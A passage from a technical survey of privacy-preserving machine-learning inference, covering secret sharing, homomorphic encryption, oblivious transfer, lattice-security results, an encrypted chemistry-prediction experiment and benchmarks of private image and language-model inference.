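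#### Several servers

The owner and the client can instead split the weights and the query into shares and send them to servers run by different organisations. PUMA, a system for language models, uses three servers. In a common three-server scheme, the secret is the sum of three random-looking parts, and each server gets two. For example, modulo 100, the secret 12 might be split into 85, 40 and 87. The first server holds 85 and 40, the second 40 and 87, and the third 87 and 85. Each server is missing one part, so it learns nothing about the secret, but any two servers can recover it together.

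The extra trust makes multiplication much more efficient. The product of two shared numbers is the sum of nine smaller products, each pairing one part of the first number with one part of the second. For each pair, at least one server holds both parts and can multiply them on its own. The servers then exchange a little data to refresh their shares, and need no oblivious transfer.

Security depends on who runs the servers. Evans and colleagues describe a company that protects its login keys by splitting them between two of its own servers, which have different software and different staff. An intruder would have to break into both, but the company itself could still put the keys together. A cloud company that ran every server in a private-inference system could likewise reconstruct the model and the query. Rathee and colleagues call it "untenable" to assume that a third party will not collude.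 That seems too strong for the Danish beet auction, where one of the three parties was the farmers' own association.

#### A dealer

A dealer hands out random numbers before the computation starts and never sees the query or the weights. Suppose two parties hold shares of 12 and 30 and want shares of the product, again modulo 100. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 31 and 58, multiplies them to get 98, and gives each party a share of each of the three numbers. Each party subtracts its shares of 31 and 58 from its shares of 12 and 30, and the parties combine their results to reveal the differences, 81 and 72. Nobody can learn anything about 12 and 30 from these differences without knowing something about the dealer's numbers. The product is then 98 + 81 × 58 + 72 × 31 + 81 × 72, which is 60 modulo 100, the same as 12 × 30. Each party can compute its share of this sum alone, because every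 term contains at most one secret number.

If the dealer tells either party its numbers, that party can add 31 to 81 and recover the 12. The client and the owner must therefore trust a dealer not to collude just as much as they would trust a server, even though the dealer handles less sensitive data. The two parties can also make these numbers themselves with OT, which removes the dealer but requires more computation and traffic.

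SIGMA, which set the 13-billion-parameter record in Das and colleagues' audit, uses a dealer to supply a more elaborate kind of random data. So the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection depended on a helper that standard 2PC does not need.

#### One server and encrypted data

With HE alone, the client encrypts the query under its own key. The query stays secret even if the server breaks the protocol, provided the server can't see how the client reacts to the decrypted answer. A dishonest server can still return a wrong answer. Hiding the weights from the client takes extra care, because the small errors inside an HE ciphertext can carry traces of the numbers the server multiplied it by. Designers can mask these traces with additional random noise.

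As in standard 2PC, the server usually holds the weights unencrypted, so a cloud host can read them. The owner can encrypt the weights as well, but then each multiplication requires more computation and someone has to hold the key. A client with the key could work with the host to decrypt the weights, and an owner with the key could work with the host to decrypt the query. Splitting the key between the owner and the client solves this problem, but then the owner has to help decrypt every answer.

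### The hard problems underneath

Unlike OT and HE, secret sharing doesn't rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. A server with too few shares learns nothing, however powerful its computers.

The few slow transfers that start an OT extension mostly rely on the difficulty of the Diffie–Hellman problem on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, and also the factoring problem behind Rabin's version. Designers can replace these transfers with versions based on other problems, which adds little work overall because there are so few transfers. The extension also needs a hash function whose outputs look random. Proofs often model it as a truly random function, an idealisation that Evans and colleagues describe as heuristic but widely accepted.

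Solving the noisy equations that protect silent OT is a problem called learning parity with noise. Each equation gives the XOR of some secret bits, for example "the first, fourth and ninth bits XOR to 1", but some of the answers are wrong. If they were all correct, a computer could quickly solve the system by adding equations together to eliminate unknowns, but the errors make the result less reliable with each addition. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the sum of 500 equations is right about 50.002% of the time, barely better than chance.

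Most HE schemes rely on learning with errors, a similar problem with larger numbers in which every answer is slightly off. For example, if the secrets are 3 and 5, an attacker might see 2x + 4y = 10 modulo 17, when the correct answer is 9. Solving a large system of these equations amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point, where a lattice is a regular grid in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To save space, HE schemes use ring learning with errors (ring-LWE), which generates many equations from the coefficients of one polynomial. A system of 8,192 equations with 8,192 unknowns would ordinarily need about 67 million coefficients, but the ring version needs only 8,192. However, this also gives the lattice extra algebraic structure, which an attacker might be able to use.

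### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit this structure, two weeks after showing it to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) confirms that the attack applies to some versions of ring-LWE and of module-LWE, a close relative that combines several ring components. The US standards for quantum-resistant key exchange and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on module-LWE.

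CIRG gives the running time, ignoring less important factors, as n raised to the power poly(k)·log n, where n is the degree (the number of coefficients in each polynomial) and k is the rank (the number of components). When k is fixed, the time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. As a rough illustration, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, but raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The actual attack takes far more computation than this. According to CIRG, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the smallest versions of the US standards, and older attacks need vastly less computation.

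The first reactions were stronger. Just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider ring-LWE and module-LWE hard for quantum computers. After the paper's release, Aaronson added in an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can slow the growth of the required computation with rank.

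CIRG's assessment does not mention HE, but the attack's dependence on degree is relevant to it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and add components to increase security. HE schemes usually have a single component with a degree in the thousands or tens of thousands, often over the same family of rings that the attack targets. The new algorithm improves most on older ones at high degrees, but this does not mean the attack is practical against HE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that the attack needs an extremely large degree, without giving a threshold, and that the sizes of the errors and the modulus also strongly affect whether it works. Neither Ryan nor CIRG estimates how much computation the attack would need against HE.

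CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. This matters for private inference because a host can store ciphertexts and attack them later. If a medical query has to stay secret for thirty years, its encryption has to withstand any attack developed in that time. For now, though, the older public-key methods behind many base transfers are the weaker point, since CIRG says a quantum computer could break existing systems of that kind with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

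Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the same point in defence of the field. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells HE products. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, derives a slightly faster attack for ordinary computers on ring-LWE when the secret consists of zeros and ones. The attack relies on a theorem from other recent work and would help only at astronomically large problem sizes.

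In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved that ring-LWE is hard if certain problems on ideal lattices, a highly structured kind of lattice, are hard in the worst case. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog argued that ideal lattices have been so badly damaged that no expert would now rely on them as a foundation. If those problems turned out not to be hard, the argument for ring-LWE would be weaker, but that alone would not provide a way to break it.

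HE could in principle use unstructured lattices instead. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on those, and CIRG regards some of its other results as evidence for their security. But switching would lose the efficiency that led designers to use rings.

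## The kernel ridge regression experiment

Testing a new compound for toxicity can take years and cost millions of dollars, and the companies that pay for such tests rarely publish the results. In December 2022 Weinreich and colleagues proposed that these companies could sell predictions instead. A company would train a model on its secret measurements, and a client would submit a secret molecule and receive a single number. The company would run the model on its own machine, so the model's owner would also be its host. Weinreich and colleagues tested this on public data that they treated as secret.

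### The model

Kernel ridge regression relies on similar molecules having similar properties. The two sides first agree on a way to turn any molecule into a list of numbers of fixed length, called its representation. To make a prediction, the model compares the query's representation, X_Q, with the representations X₁ to X_N of all N molecules in the training set:

prediction = Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−‖Xᵢ − X_Q‖² / 2σ²)

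The exponential is a Gaussian similarity, which equals 1 when two representations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. σ controls how fast it falls. The weight αᵢ determines how much training molecule i adds to or subtracts from the prediction. For example, if each representation is one number, σ is 1, and there are training molecules at 1 and 3 with weights 10 and 4, then a query at 1 has similarities of 1 and 0.135 to them. The prediction is 10 × 1 + 4 × 0.135, or 10.54.

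The owner computes the weights independently and without encryption, using α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training molecules, y contains their known values, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the model from fitting noise too closely. Only the prediction formula has to run under encryption.

| Quantity | Owner knows it | Client knows it |
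|---|---|---|
| Training molecules, their values, the weights αᵢ, and λ | Yes | No |
| Query molecule | No | Yes |
| Type of representation, and σ | Yes | Yes |
| Distances and similarities between query and training molecules | No | No |
| Prediction | No | Yes |

The distances and similarities must stay hidden from both the client and the model owner, because distances from a few known points are enough to fix a position. A client who saw them could send repeated queries and, as Weinreich and colleagues point out, map the region of chemistry that the training set covers. The owner could locate the client's molecule even more easily, because one query would give it the distances to thousands of molecules it already knows. The protocol therefore has to compute the whole sum in secret and reveal only the total.

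### How MASCOT deals with cheating

For this, Weinreich and colleagues used MASCOT ("malicious arithmetic secure computation with oblivious transfer"), which Marcel Keller, Emmanuela Orsini and Peter Scholl published in 2016. It protects each party even if the other doesn't follow the protocol.

With ordinary secret shares, a party can add 5 to its share of a number, which raises the number by 5, and nobody notices. MASCOT prevents this by giving every secret number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. Suppose the parties calculate modulo 101, the number is 12 and the key is 37. The tag is 12 × 37, which leaves a remainder of 40. Each party holds only a share of the number, the key and the tag. If a party adds 5 to its share of the number, the number becomes 17, and the matching tag would be 23. The cheating party would have to add 84 to its share of the tag, but it can't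 work out the 84 without knowing the key. The parties can check the tags without revealing the key, and when they do, the honest party sees the mismatch and stops. A guess would succeed one time in 101 here, and almost never with the much larger moduli that real protocols use.

Adding two numbers still requires no communication, because the tag of a sum is the sum of the tags. To multiply, the parties use up Beaver triples, each consisting of shares of two random numbers and of their product. A dealer could supply the triples, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of multi-party protocols, lists two ways to make them without one, OT and HE. Either way, the parties can do most of the work before the inputs arrive. MASCOT uses OT for both the triples and the tags, because making either involves multiplying one party's secret by the other's.

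A malicious party could also feed inconsistent inputs into the transfers and produce a triple whose third number is not the product of the first two. The parties therefore test each triple against another one, which they then discard. A cheater might still learn a few bits of the other party's numbers from whether a test passes, so the parties first combine several triples at random into one, which makes those bits useless. These safeguards require many more transfers than a semi-honest multiplication does.

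The chemists ran MASCOT in MP-SPDZ, a software package that offers 30 protocol variants through one Python-based interface, according to Keller's *MP-SPDZ*. They preferred MASCOT to fully homomorphic encryption because it needs less computation and, they say, no central server. The second reason is weak, since the owner can act as the server under HE. The lower computation comes with heavier traffic under OT, and MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* recommends OT over HE for smaller tasks. Data transfer was the main bottleneck in the experiment, so one of the package's HE-based protocols might have been faster, but Weinreich and colleagues report no such comparison.

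### The test

The experiment used kernel ridge regression to predict the atomisation energy of molecules in QM9, a public database of small organic molecules. A molecule's atomisation energy is the energy contained in all its bonds. The training sets of up to 8,192 molecules and the test set of 20 came from a random sample of 30,000. The test molecules represented an industrial customer's secret molecules.

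They compared two representations. The Coulomb matrix is a list of 351 numbers based on the electrical repulsion between pairs of atomic nuclei. The other, FCHL19, has 18,720 numbers and includes the angles and surroundings of each atom, which makes the predictions more accurate. (Chemists normally use FCHL19 to compare molecules atom by atom. Here it served as one long list so that the timings would be comparable.)

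The experimenters also varied the precision, the number of bits that the parties kept when rounding fractions. Both parties ran on a single machine with ordinary server processors and exchanged messages over a virtual network, so the timings do not reflect the delays and limited bandwidth of a real connection between two organisations.

### Accuracy, time and traffic

With a precision setting of 42 bits, the errors of the encrypted and unencrypted predictions were visually indistinguishable at every training-set size. Lower precision was faster but less reliable. At 15 bits, the FCHL19 predictions became much worse once the training set reached 128 molecules, while predictions using the Coulomb matrix remained reliable up to about 2,000.

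Prediction time grew with the square of the precision. This is expected with multiplication by OT, because doubling the number of bits doubles both the number of transfers and the length of each message. A prediction at 42 bits would take about eight times as long as one at 15. But rounding error shrinks exponentially as bits are added, so users can find a setting that is accurate enough without using much more precision than they need.

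Prediction time also grew in proportion to the number of training molecules. In a separate test with 64 training molecules and shortened FCHL19 lists, it grew in proportion to the length of the list. With the full FCHL19 list and only 128 training molecules, one prediction took about an hour. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of molecules, a prediction from 8,192 molecules would take more than two and a half days.

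The figures for the Coulomb matrix are harder to interpret. Weinreich and colleagues write that FCHL19 took "more than twice as long", but its list is 53 times as long. Given the linear growth they found, the Coulomb matrix should have taken only a little over a minute for every hour FCHL19 took. A large fixed amount of time for each training molecule could explain a smaller gap, but they do not mention one.

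With a third representation, the extended-connectivity fingerprint, which is common in chemical software, one prediction from 512 training molecules required about 250 GB of traffic, or half a gigabyte per stored molecule. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than half an hour.

The million-fold estimate, which the chemists call a ballpark figure, compares an encrypted prediction with the same one in ordinary Python code. It is consistent with the hour-long prediction. Comparing a query with 128 lists of 18,720 numbers means subtracting and squaring about 2.4 million times, which an ordinary processor can do in a few milliseconds, and a million times 3.6 milliseconds is an hour.

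Whether encrypted prediction is worth the computing time depends on the alternative. For atomisation energies, the alternative is an accurate quantum calculation, which the chemists roughly estimate takes one processor hour for a molecule the size of aspirin. The molecules in QM9 are smaller. A client with the right software could therefore calculate the energy directly in about the time of one encrypted FCHL19 prediction, and would have no secret to protect. The case for encrypted prediction is much stronger for toxicity, where the alternative is a laboratory study.

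### The neural network in the supplement

The supplement describes a second experiment with far faster encrypted predictions. Weinreich and colleagues trained a neural network on unencrypted data to predict the same energies, then encrypted the network and the query molecules. The network had eight layers of 250 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear output layer. An encrypted prediction took about 1.3 seconds, and the network was slightly more accurate than unencrypted kernel ridge regression. Because prediction time did not depend on the number of training molecules, they could test the network on all of QM9.

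With 3,000 neurons per layer, a prediction took 10.4 seconds, eight times the 1.3 seconds measured with one-twelfth as many neurons. According to the paper, the time grows with the square of the number of neurons, as does the number of weights between layers. At that rate, the larger network should have taken 144 times as long as the smaller one, or about three minutes. Quadratic growth would fit both measurements if about 1.2 of the original 1.3 seconds were fixed overhead, such as waiting for messages at each layer, but two measurements are too few to test that explanation. They are also a poor basis for estimating the time for a much larger network.

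The network ran on CrypTen, a package for encrypted machine learning released by Facebook AI (2019). The chemists call it a different oblivious transfer protocol. However, Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) state in *CRYPTEN* that a trusted third party supplies the Beaver triples, for efficiency. It also supplies the random bits that CrypTen uses to convert between two kinds of secret shares, a step that every ReLU needs. Knott and colleagues planned to add OT, citing MASCOT as the method, but had not yet done so. Unless the chemists replaced this part of CrypTen, which they do not mention doing, their neural network did not use OT and depended on the trusted third party.

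CrypTen also protects only against semi-honest parties, meaning those that follow the protocol. The gap between an hour and 1.3 seconds therefore reflects at least a different model, a weaker security guarantee and a trusted dealer. Weinreich and colleagues describe their two systems as a trade-off between security and efficiency, but they did not run the same model under both protocols, so their results can't separate the effect of stronger security from the effect of switching models.

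### What the client can still learn

A client who knows how prediction time grows with the training set can estimate the number of hidden molecules from how long a prediction takes. Weinreich and colleagues suggest that the owner could add a random number of duplicate molecules to disguise the total. This works, but each duplicate slows every prediction. The client may not need to time the prediction at all, because both parties run the same public formula and have to agree on how many terms it has.

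A client can also query molecules whose energies it already knows. An unusually small error suggests that the training set contains a similar molecule. The chemists doubt that this is a serious threat, since the client might need more known molecules than the training set holds, and they point out that the same test lets an honest client check the model's quality. Their argument is convincing for a client who wants to map the entire training set, but less so for a rival who only wants a hint about whether the company has studied one compound. They also advise the owner to use only one trained model, because predictions from several models trained on different parts of the data would reveal how much the models disagree, and earlier attacks on other systems had used that kind of information.

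The most serious possibility is that a client could reconstruct training molecules through a series of specially designed queries. Weinreich and colleagues found no published example of this for kernel ridge regression but could not rule it out. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call it "impossible to extract any molecular information" from encrypted predictions alone. That claim is too strong, because MASCOT hides everything except the prediction, which is what such a client would use.

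*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) had already shown this kind of leak in kernel logistic regression, which, like kernel ridge regression, compares each query with stored training examples, but returns the probability of each of several categories. The model recognised handwritten digits and stored 20 training images. Using only the model's answers, an attacker who knew how many images it stored could recover pictures that resembled individual training images. Against a second model that stored 1,257 images, an attacker who wrongly assumed there were only 10 still recovered something like the average picture of each digit.

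The chemists' model would be harder to attack. It returns one number per query, while the digit model returned ten probabilities, and it has nearly 2.9 million unknowns (8,192 molecules with 351 numbers each), compared with 1,490 for the smaller digit model. Slow encrypted predictions also help the owner. The attack on the smaller digit model used 50,000 equations, or 5,000 queries at ten equations each, which would take about seven months at an hour per query. If the cryptography became faster, the owner would need another way to limit queries.

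Encryption also makes it hard for a client to find out why the model made a prediction, or whether biased training data affected it. Knott and colleagues mention a similar problem with CrypTen, where nobody can inspect a network's intermediate values unless all the parties agree to reveal them.

### What carries over to language models

The million-fold figure comes from a model that compares each new molecule with its whole training set. Doubling the number of training molecules doubles the number of comparisons, even if the extra data barely improve the result. A neural network uses its training data to set its weights and does not need the data afterwards, so the computation for each prediction depends on the number of weights and the length of the input. A language model trained on twice as much text is no slower if its size stays the same, and its timing does not reveal how much text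 it was trained on.

Ridge regression without the kernel has the same advantage. It fits one coefficient to each feature of the data, so the model stays the same size however many examples it is trained on. In 2013, Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues used this to train a model on other people's private records (*Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records*). They added up the records under HE, then solved for the coefficients with a garbled circuit whose size did not depend on the number of records. Training on 100 million records with 20 features each took 8.75 hours. The system needed two parties who would not collude.

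The time per multiplication does not generalize either. Computing 2.4 million squared differences in an hour works out to about 1.5 milliseconds each. When Lu and colleagues used OT to multiply two 768 by 768 matrices, each multiplication took about 2 microseconds, roughly 700 times less, even though their two machines communicated over a one-gigabit link. Their protocol was secure only against semi-honest parties, and it packed 768 products into each transfer, while the chemists' program computed the distances element by element.

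But a faster protocol can still have a worse ratio if the computation it is compared with is also faster. The chemists compared theirs with Python code on ordinary processors. Language models run on graphics processors, which could finish that matrix product in about ten microseconds, while the OT version took 160 seconds, more than ten million times as long.

At the other extreme, Knott and colleagues found that CrypTen was only about 300 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary software on a small text classifier and a speech recogniser when both ran on graphics processors. Those tests used a trusted dealer and semi-honest parties that shared one machine. Graphics processors in the same machine can exchange data about 20 times as fast as those in two machines joined by a high-speed data-centre link, and a connection between two companies would usually be slower still.

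## Experiments on image networks

Image networks were the main test for private inference from 2016 to 2022, and the experiments gradually showed which steps suit OT. In 2016, CryptoNets, an encrypted neural network, took about five minutes to recognise one handwritten digit. In 2022, two machines on a wide-area connection could privately sort a colour photograph into one of a thousand categories in half that time.

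CryptoNets used HE alone. To avoid comparisons, it squared each number where an ordinary network would apply ReLU. Its test images came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small black-and-white images of digits that most early papers used.

### Digits and thumbnails

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) divides the work between two servers that do not collude. It is mainly for training models, but it can also make predictions, and it can split the model into shares so that neither server can read the weights. Before any data arrive, the servers prepare Beaver triples with either OT or HE. They evaluate ReLU with a small garbled circuit that adds the two shares and outputs the sign of the sum.

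The test network had about 118,000 weights. With both servers in the same region, recognising one digit took 4.7 seconds of preparation and 0.18 seconds once the image arrived. With one server on each coast of the United States, these steps took 17.8 and 0.57 seconds. Mohassel and Zhang do not report how much network traffic these predictions generated.

An early comparison of OT and HE for a training task measured the time to prepare triples for a linear regression on 10,000 examples with 1,000 features each. With the machines in the same region, OT took 80 seconds and HE took 1,601. With the machines on opposite coasts, HE took almost the same time, 1,627 seconds, but OT took 4,097. OT had to send 19 GB, while HE sent only 0.1 GB. The HE scheme was slow and encrypted each number separately, taking about 3 milliseconds for each, some 10,000 times as long as one extended OT.

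In the same year, Liu, Juuti and colleagues removed much of that delay in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* by packing 4,096 numbers into each ciphertext. The first layer of the digit network multiplies 784 inputs by 128 rows of weights. This takes 100,352 multiplications under encryption if done one number at a time, but 25 with packing. The whole network needed 0.9 seconds of preparation, 0.14 seconds online and 15.8 MB of traffic.

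(Rathee and colleagues later grouped MiniONN with the systems that use OT for matrix products. In fact it prepares those products with HE, and OT comes in mainly through the garbled circuits.)

Unlike CryptoNets, MiniONN could run an already trained network without replacing its ReLUs, which made harder tests possible. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images of aeroplanes, birds and other everyday things. The network had seven convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Private protocols treat this operation as a matrix product. Classifying one image took 472 seconds of preparation and 72 seconds online, with about 9 GB of traffic. Liu and colleagues considered these time and traffic requirements too high.

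Liu and colleagues attributed the thumbnail network's overhead to its activations. The network computes about 173,000 ReLUs, and two-thirds of its traffic came in the online phase, which consists mostly of evaluating garbled circuits. Using a smaller network can reduce this overhead. When they cut a digit recogniser to a quarter of its original width, its online time fell from 5.7 to 1.5 seconds and its online traffic from 637 to 159 MB, while accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.4%.

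MiniONN also ran a small network that predicts the next word of a text, taking about 18 seconds per prediction. That network uses smooth S-shaped functions, which Liu and colleagues replaced with about a dozen straight segments with almost no loss of quality. When they tried SecureML's three-segment substitute instead, the network's error grew without limit, so an approximation that works for recognizing digits may fail on other tasks.

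### Faster products, same garbled circuits

The next two systems kept garbled circuits for ReLU and improved the HE. Gazelle, which Chiraag Juvekar, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Anantha Chandrakasan published in 2018, introduced better ways to compute convolutions on packed ciphertexts, which each hold many numbers. Packing makes multiplication efficient, but to add numbers in different positions, the server must first shift them so they align. Each shift, called a rotation, is slow, so Gazelle arranges the data to need fewer rotations.

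Delphi, from Pratyush Mishra and colleagues in 2020, moved homomorphic encryption (HE) out of the online phase. Before the query, the client picks random masks, and the two parties use HE to multiply the weights by those masks. When the query arrives, the owner computes the linear layers using only ordinary arithmetic on masked numbers.

Rathee and colleagues timed Delphi on MiniONN's thumbnail network when they tested their own system, CrypTFlow2. Delphi took 40.9 seconds and transferred 3.17 GB, compared with MiniONN's 544 seconds and 9 GB on different machines. The matrix products accounted for 10.7 seconds and 0.02 GB of Delphi's total, so almost all the traffic came from the non-linear layers.

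CrypTFlow2 replaces the garbled circuits with the OT-based comparison protocol described earlier. On the same network, this cut the non-linear layers' time from 30.2 seconds to 1.0 and their traffic from 3.15 GB to 0.28 GB. The abstract's claim of "20×-30× less time" than the best previous system applies only to these layers. If the products still take 10.7 seconds, the whole prediction takes 11.7 seconds instead of 40.9, which is 3.5 times as fast. Traffic for the whole prediction fell tenfold.

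### OT against HE on full-size photographs

CrypTFlow2 can compute matrix products with either OT or HE, and always uses OT for the non-linear layers. This let Rathee and colleagues compare the two methods in the same system, on networks used in practice.

The experiments used three networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are typically 224 pixels square and fall into a thousand categories. SqueezeNet is a compact network with 26 convolutional layers and about 2 million ReLUs per image. ResNet50 has 53 convolutional layers and 9 million ReLUs, and DenseNet121 has 121 convolutional layers and 15 million ReLUs. Each party had one four-core machine with 16 GB of memory. In the fast setting, both machines were in western Europe, with a connection of 377 MB per second and a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds. In the slow setting, one machine was in the eastern United States, and the connection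 was 40 MB per second with a round trip of 80 milliseconds.

| Network | Method for products | Time within Europe (seconds) | Time across the Atlantic (seconds) | Traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | OT | 44.3 | 293.6 | 26.07 |
| SqueezeNet | HE | 59.2 | 156.6 | 5.27 |
| ResNet50 | OT | 619.4 | 3,611.6 | 370.84 |
| ResNet50 | HE | 545.8 | 936.0 | 32.43 |
| DenseNet121 | OT | 371.4 | 2,257.7 | 217.19 |
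| DenseNet121 | HE | 463.2 | 1,124.7 | 35.56 |

Across the Atlantic, HE was about twice as fast as OT on SqueezeNet and DenseNet121 and nearly four times as fast on ResNet50. Within Europe, OT was faster except on ResNet50.

ResNet50 is the exception because it needs 37-bit numbers to keep its accuracy, while the other two networks need only 32 bits. OT traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the five extra bits add about a third to the traffic, which was enough to cancel OT's advantage.

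The transatlantic times for OT may be too low for the stated link speed. At 40 MB per second, sending 371 GB would take at least 83 minutes, even with both directions fully used, but the ResNet50 run took 60 minutes. The link must have carried data faster than stated, perhaps because the program opened several connections at once.

The comparison also depends on how well each method's code was written. Rathee and colleagues started from Delphi's HE code, and their changes cut the time for ResNet50's first convolution from 306 seconds to 18. With the original code, HE would have done much worse in the comparison.

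The ReLU layers ran more efficiently with OT than with garbled circuits. For ResNet50, they used 5.23 GB with OT and 39.19 GB with garbled circuits. OT also cut their running time from 136.5 seconds to 16.4 within Europe, and from 1,285 seconds to 69 across the Atlantic.

These gains matter far more in the HE version, which needs much less traffic for products, than in the version that also uses OT for products, where ReLU accounts for only 1.4% of ResNet50's traffic. The HE version works modulo a prime number, which makes it harder to find a number's sign, so its ReLUs take 8.55 GB with OT and 84.02 GB with garbled circuits. With garbled circuits, the whole prediction would have needed about 108 GB instead of 32, and about 57 minutes across the Atlantic instead of 16.

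So HE replaced OT for the matrix products, except on very fast connections, while OT was still used for the non-linear steps. The HE version can also hide from the client the size and stride of the convolution filters, which the OT version reveals. In both versions, the client has to know the number of bits, which reveals a little about the weights.

### Exact and approximate rounding

Rathee and colleagues also wanted the result of the private computation to match that of the ordinary computation bit for bit, which most earlier systems did not guarantee. Truncation, the division by a power of two that must follow each multiplication of fractions, makes this difficult.

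Mohassel and Zhang let each party divide its own share, which needs no communication. For example, suppose the parties calculate modulo 256 and want to divide a secret 50 by 16, which should give 3. The first party divides its share and drops the remainder. The second party first subtracts 256 from its share to get a negative number, then does the same. The outcome depends on how the 50 happens to be split:

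| First share | Second share | First party's result | Second party's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 106, read as −150 | 12 | −9 | 3 |
| 208 | 98, read as −158 | 13 | −9 | 4 |
| 30 | 20, read as −236 | 1 | −14 | −13 |

With shares of 208 and 98, the answer is one too high because of the dropped remainders. With shares of 30 and 20, it is completely wrong, because the method relies on the shares adding up to 306, which is 50 modulo 256, and these add up to 50. This larger error happens whenever the first share is below 50, or about one time in five.

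Larger numbers make the failure much rarer. Mohassel and Zhang proved that with 64-bit numbers and secrets no larger than 2³², it happens at most once in about two billion divisions. They estimated that a typical training run had a one in a few thousand chance of containing any such failure. Off-by-one errors are common, but they made no visible difference in their tests on digits as long as the fractions had 13 bits. With 6 bits, the accuracy jumped up and down during training.

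Training can recover from a bad step because later steps push the model back towards a good solution. A prediction has no such correction, and an error in an early layer passes through every later layer. Rathee and colleagues cite Delphi's experiments as evidence that approximate arithmetic can noticeably reduce accuracy in practice.

To get an exact answer, the parties read their shares as signed numbers, divide, round down, and then make two corrections. In the example, they must add 1 if the two remainders total 16 or more. They must also add or subtract 16 if both shares have the same sign and the secret has the opposite one. Each condition depends on both shares, so the parties have to run secure comparisons to check them. MiniONN did its exact rounding inside a garbled circuit. CrypTFlow2 uses OT instead, which takes less than a fifth of the traffic for 32-bit numbers. It also postpones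 the division until after ReLU where it can. Every number is then known to be zero or positive, so the parties can skip the comparison that finds the sign.

Exact rounding requires extra comparisons, but it also allows shorter numbers, which partly offsets the added traffic. A system with approximate rounding needs 64-bit numbers to keep bad failures rare. With 32-bit numbers and secrets up to 2²⁰, the same bound allows one failure in 2,048 divisions. SqueezeNet has about 2 million ReLUs, so rounding one number for each could produce about a thousand wildly wrong values per photograph. Exact rounding let Rathee and colleagues use 32 or 37 bits. By their formula for OT products, 64-bit numbers would have tripled the product traffic for ResNet50 and quadrupled it for the other two networks. The shorter numbers barely changed ResNet50's accuracy, which was 76.45%, compared with 76.47% for the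 original network.

### Cheetah

Zhicong Huang, Wen-jie Lu and two colleagues published Cheetah in 2022. It builds on the same split between HE and OT. It computes products under HE by writing the numbers as polynomial coefficients, as described earlier, which removes the need for rotations. It also works modulo a power of two, so the ReLUs don't need the extra work that a prime modulus causes. It uses silent OT for the non-linear layers.

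Cheetah also loosened the rounding again. It corrects large errors but leaves off-by-one errors, because fixing those takes most of the communication and image networks tolerate them well. Running ResNet50 over a wide-area connection took less than two and a half minutes and 2.3 GB of traffic. By its designers' measurements, Cheetah was between five and six times as fast as CrypTFlow2 and used about a thirteenth of the traffic. Several of its designers later built BumbleBee, a system for transformers.

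### Outside the data centre

In each of these experiments, one team ran both computers, and both were powerful. A real client might have only a phone, which would have to do its share of the cryptography, and a much slower connection. At 100 megabits per second, transferring the data for one ResNet50 prediction would take about 46 minutes with CrypTFlow2 (32 GB) and about three minutes with Cheetah (2.3 GB), not counting computation.

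The published times are also for one query at a time. Even within Europe, CrypTFlow2's HE version occupied a server for about nine minutes per photograph. A service receiving one photograph per second would need roughly 550 such servers and a connection of about 280 gigabits per second.

Preparing in advance does not avoid this, because the parties can use the prepared material only once. It only shortens the wait for an individual client. MiniONN's thumbnail network took 72 seconds to process a query, but each query also needed 472 seconds of preparation, so a server handling one query at a time around the clock would process only about 160 thumbnails a day.

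Mohassel and Zhang argue that fast connections are realistic for some uses, such as payment networks, where banks and merchants already have dedicated lines between them. That argument suits two large organisations better than a company and its customers. Customers are also harder to trust, but every system in this section assumes that both sides follow the protocol. That assumption holds automatically when one team runs both machines, so the benchmarks cannot show what happens when a client cheats.

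## Experiments on language models

Researchers found the same methods far less efficient on text than on photographs. According to Lu and colleagues, early private runs of BERT-base, a text classifier with 110 million weights, needed up to 90 GB of traffic, and a vision transformer with the same 12 layers needed about 262 GB. Later systems needed much less traffic. In 2025, two machines used 6.3 GB of traffic to produce one token from LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. In 2026, a system without oblivious transfer brought the estimated time for a slightly larger model below 100 seconds.

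Unless stated otherwise, the systems below have two semi-honest parties, an owner and a client, and hide the weights only from the client.

### Why transformers are harder

Most of the early difficulty came from the non-linear layers. Computing one ReLU with OT takes 3,298 bits of traffic. Computing one GELU with the general-purpose OT method that preceded BumbleBee takes about 130,000 bits, some 40 times as much. BERT-base computes 4.7 million GELUs for a text of 128 tokens.

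Softmax adds about 2.4 million exponentials for the same text. Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), and each head compares every token with every other. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of GELUs but quadruples the number of exponentials.

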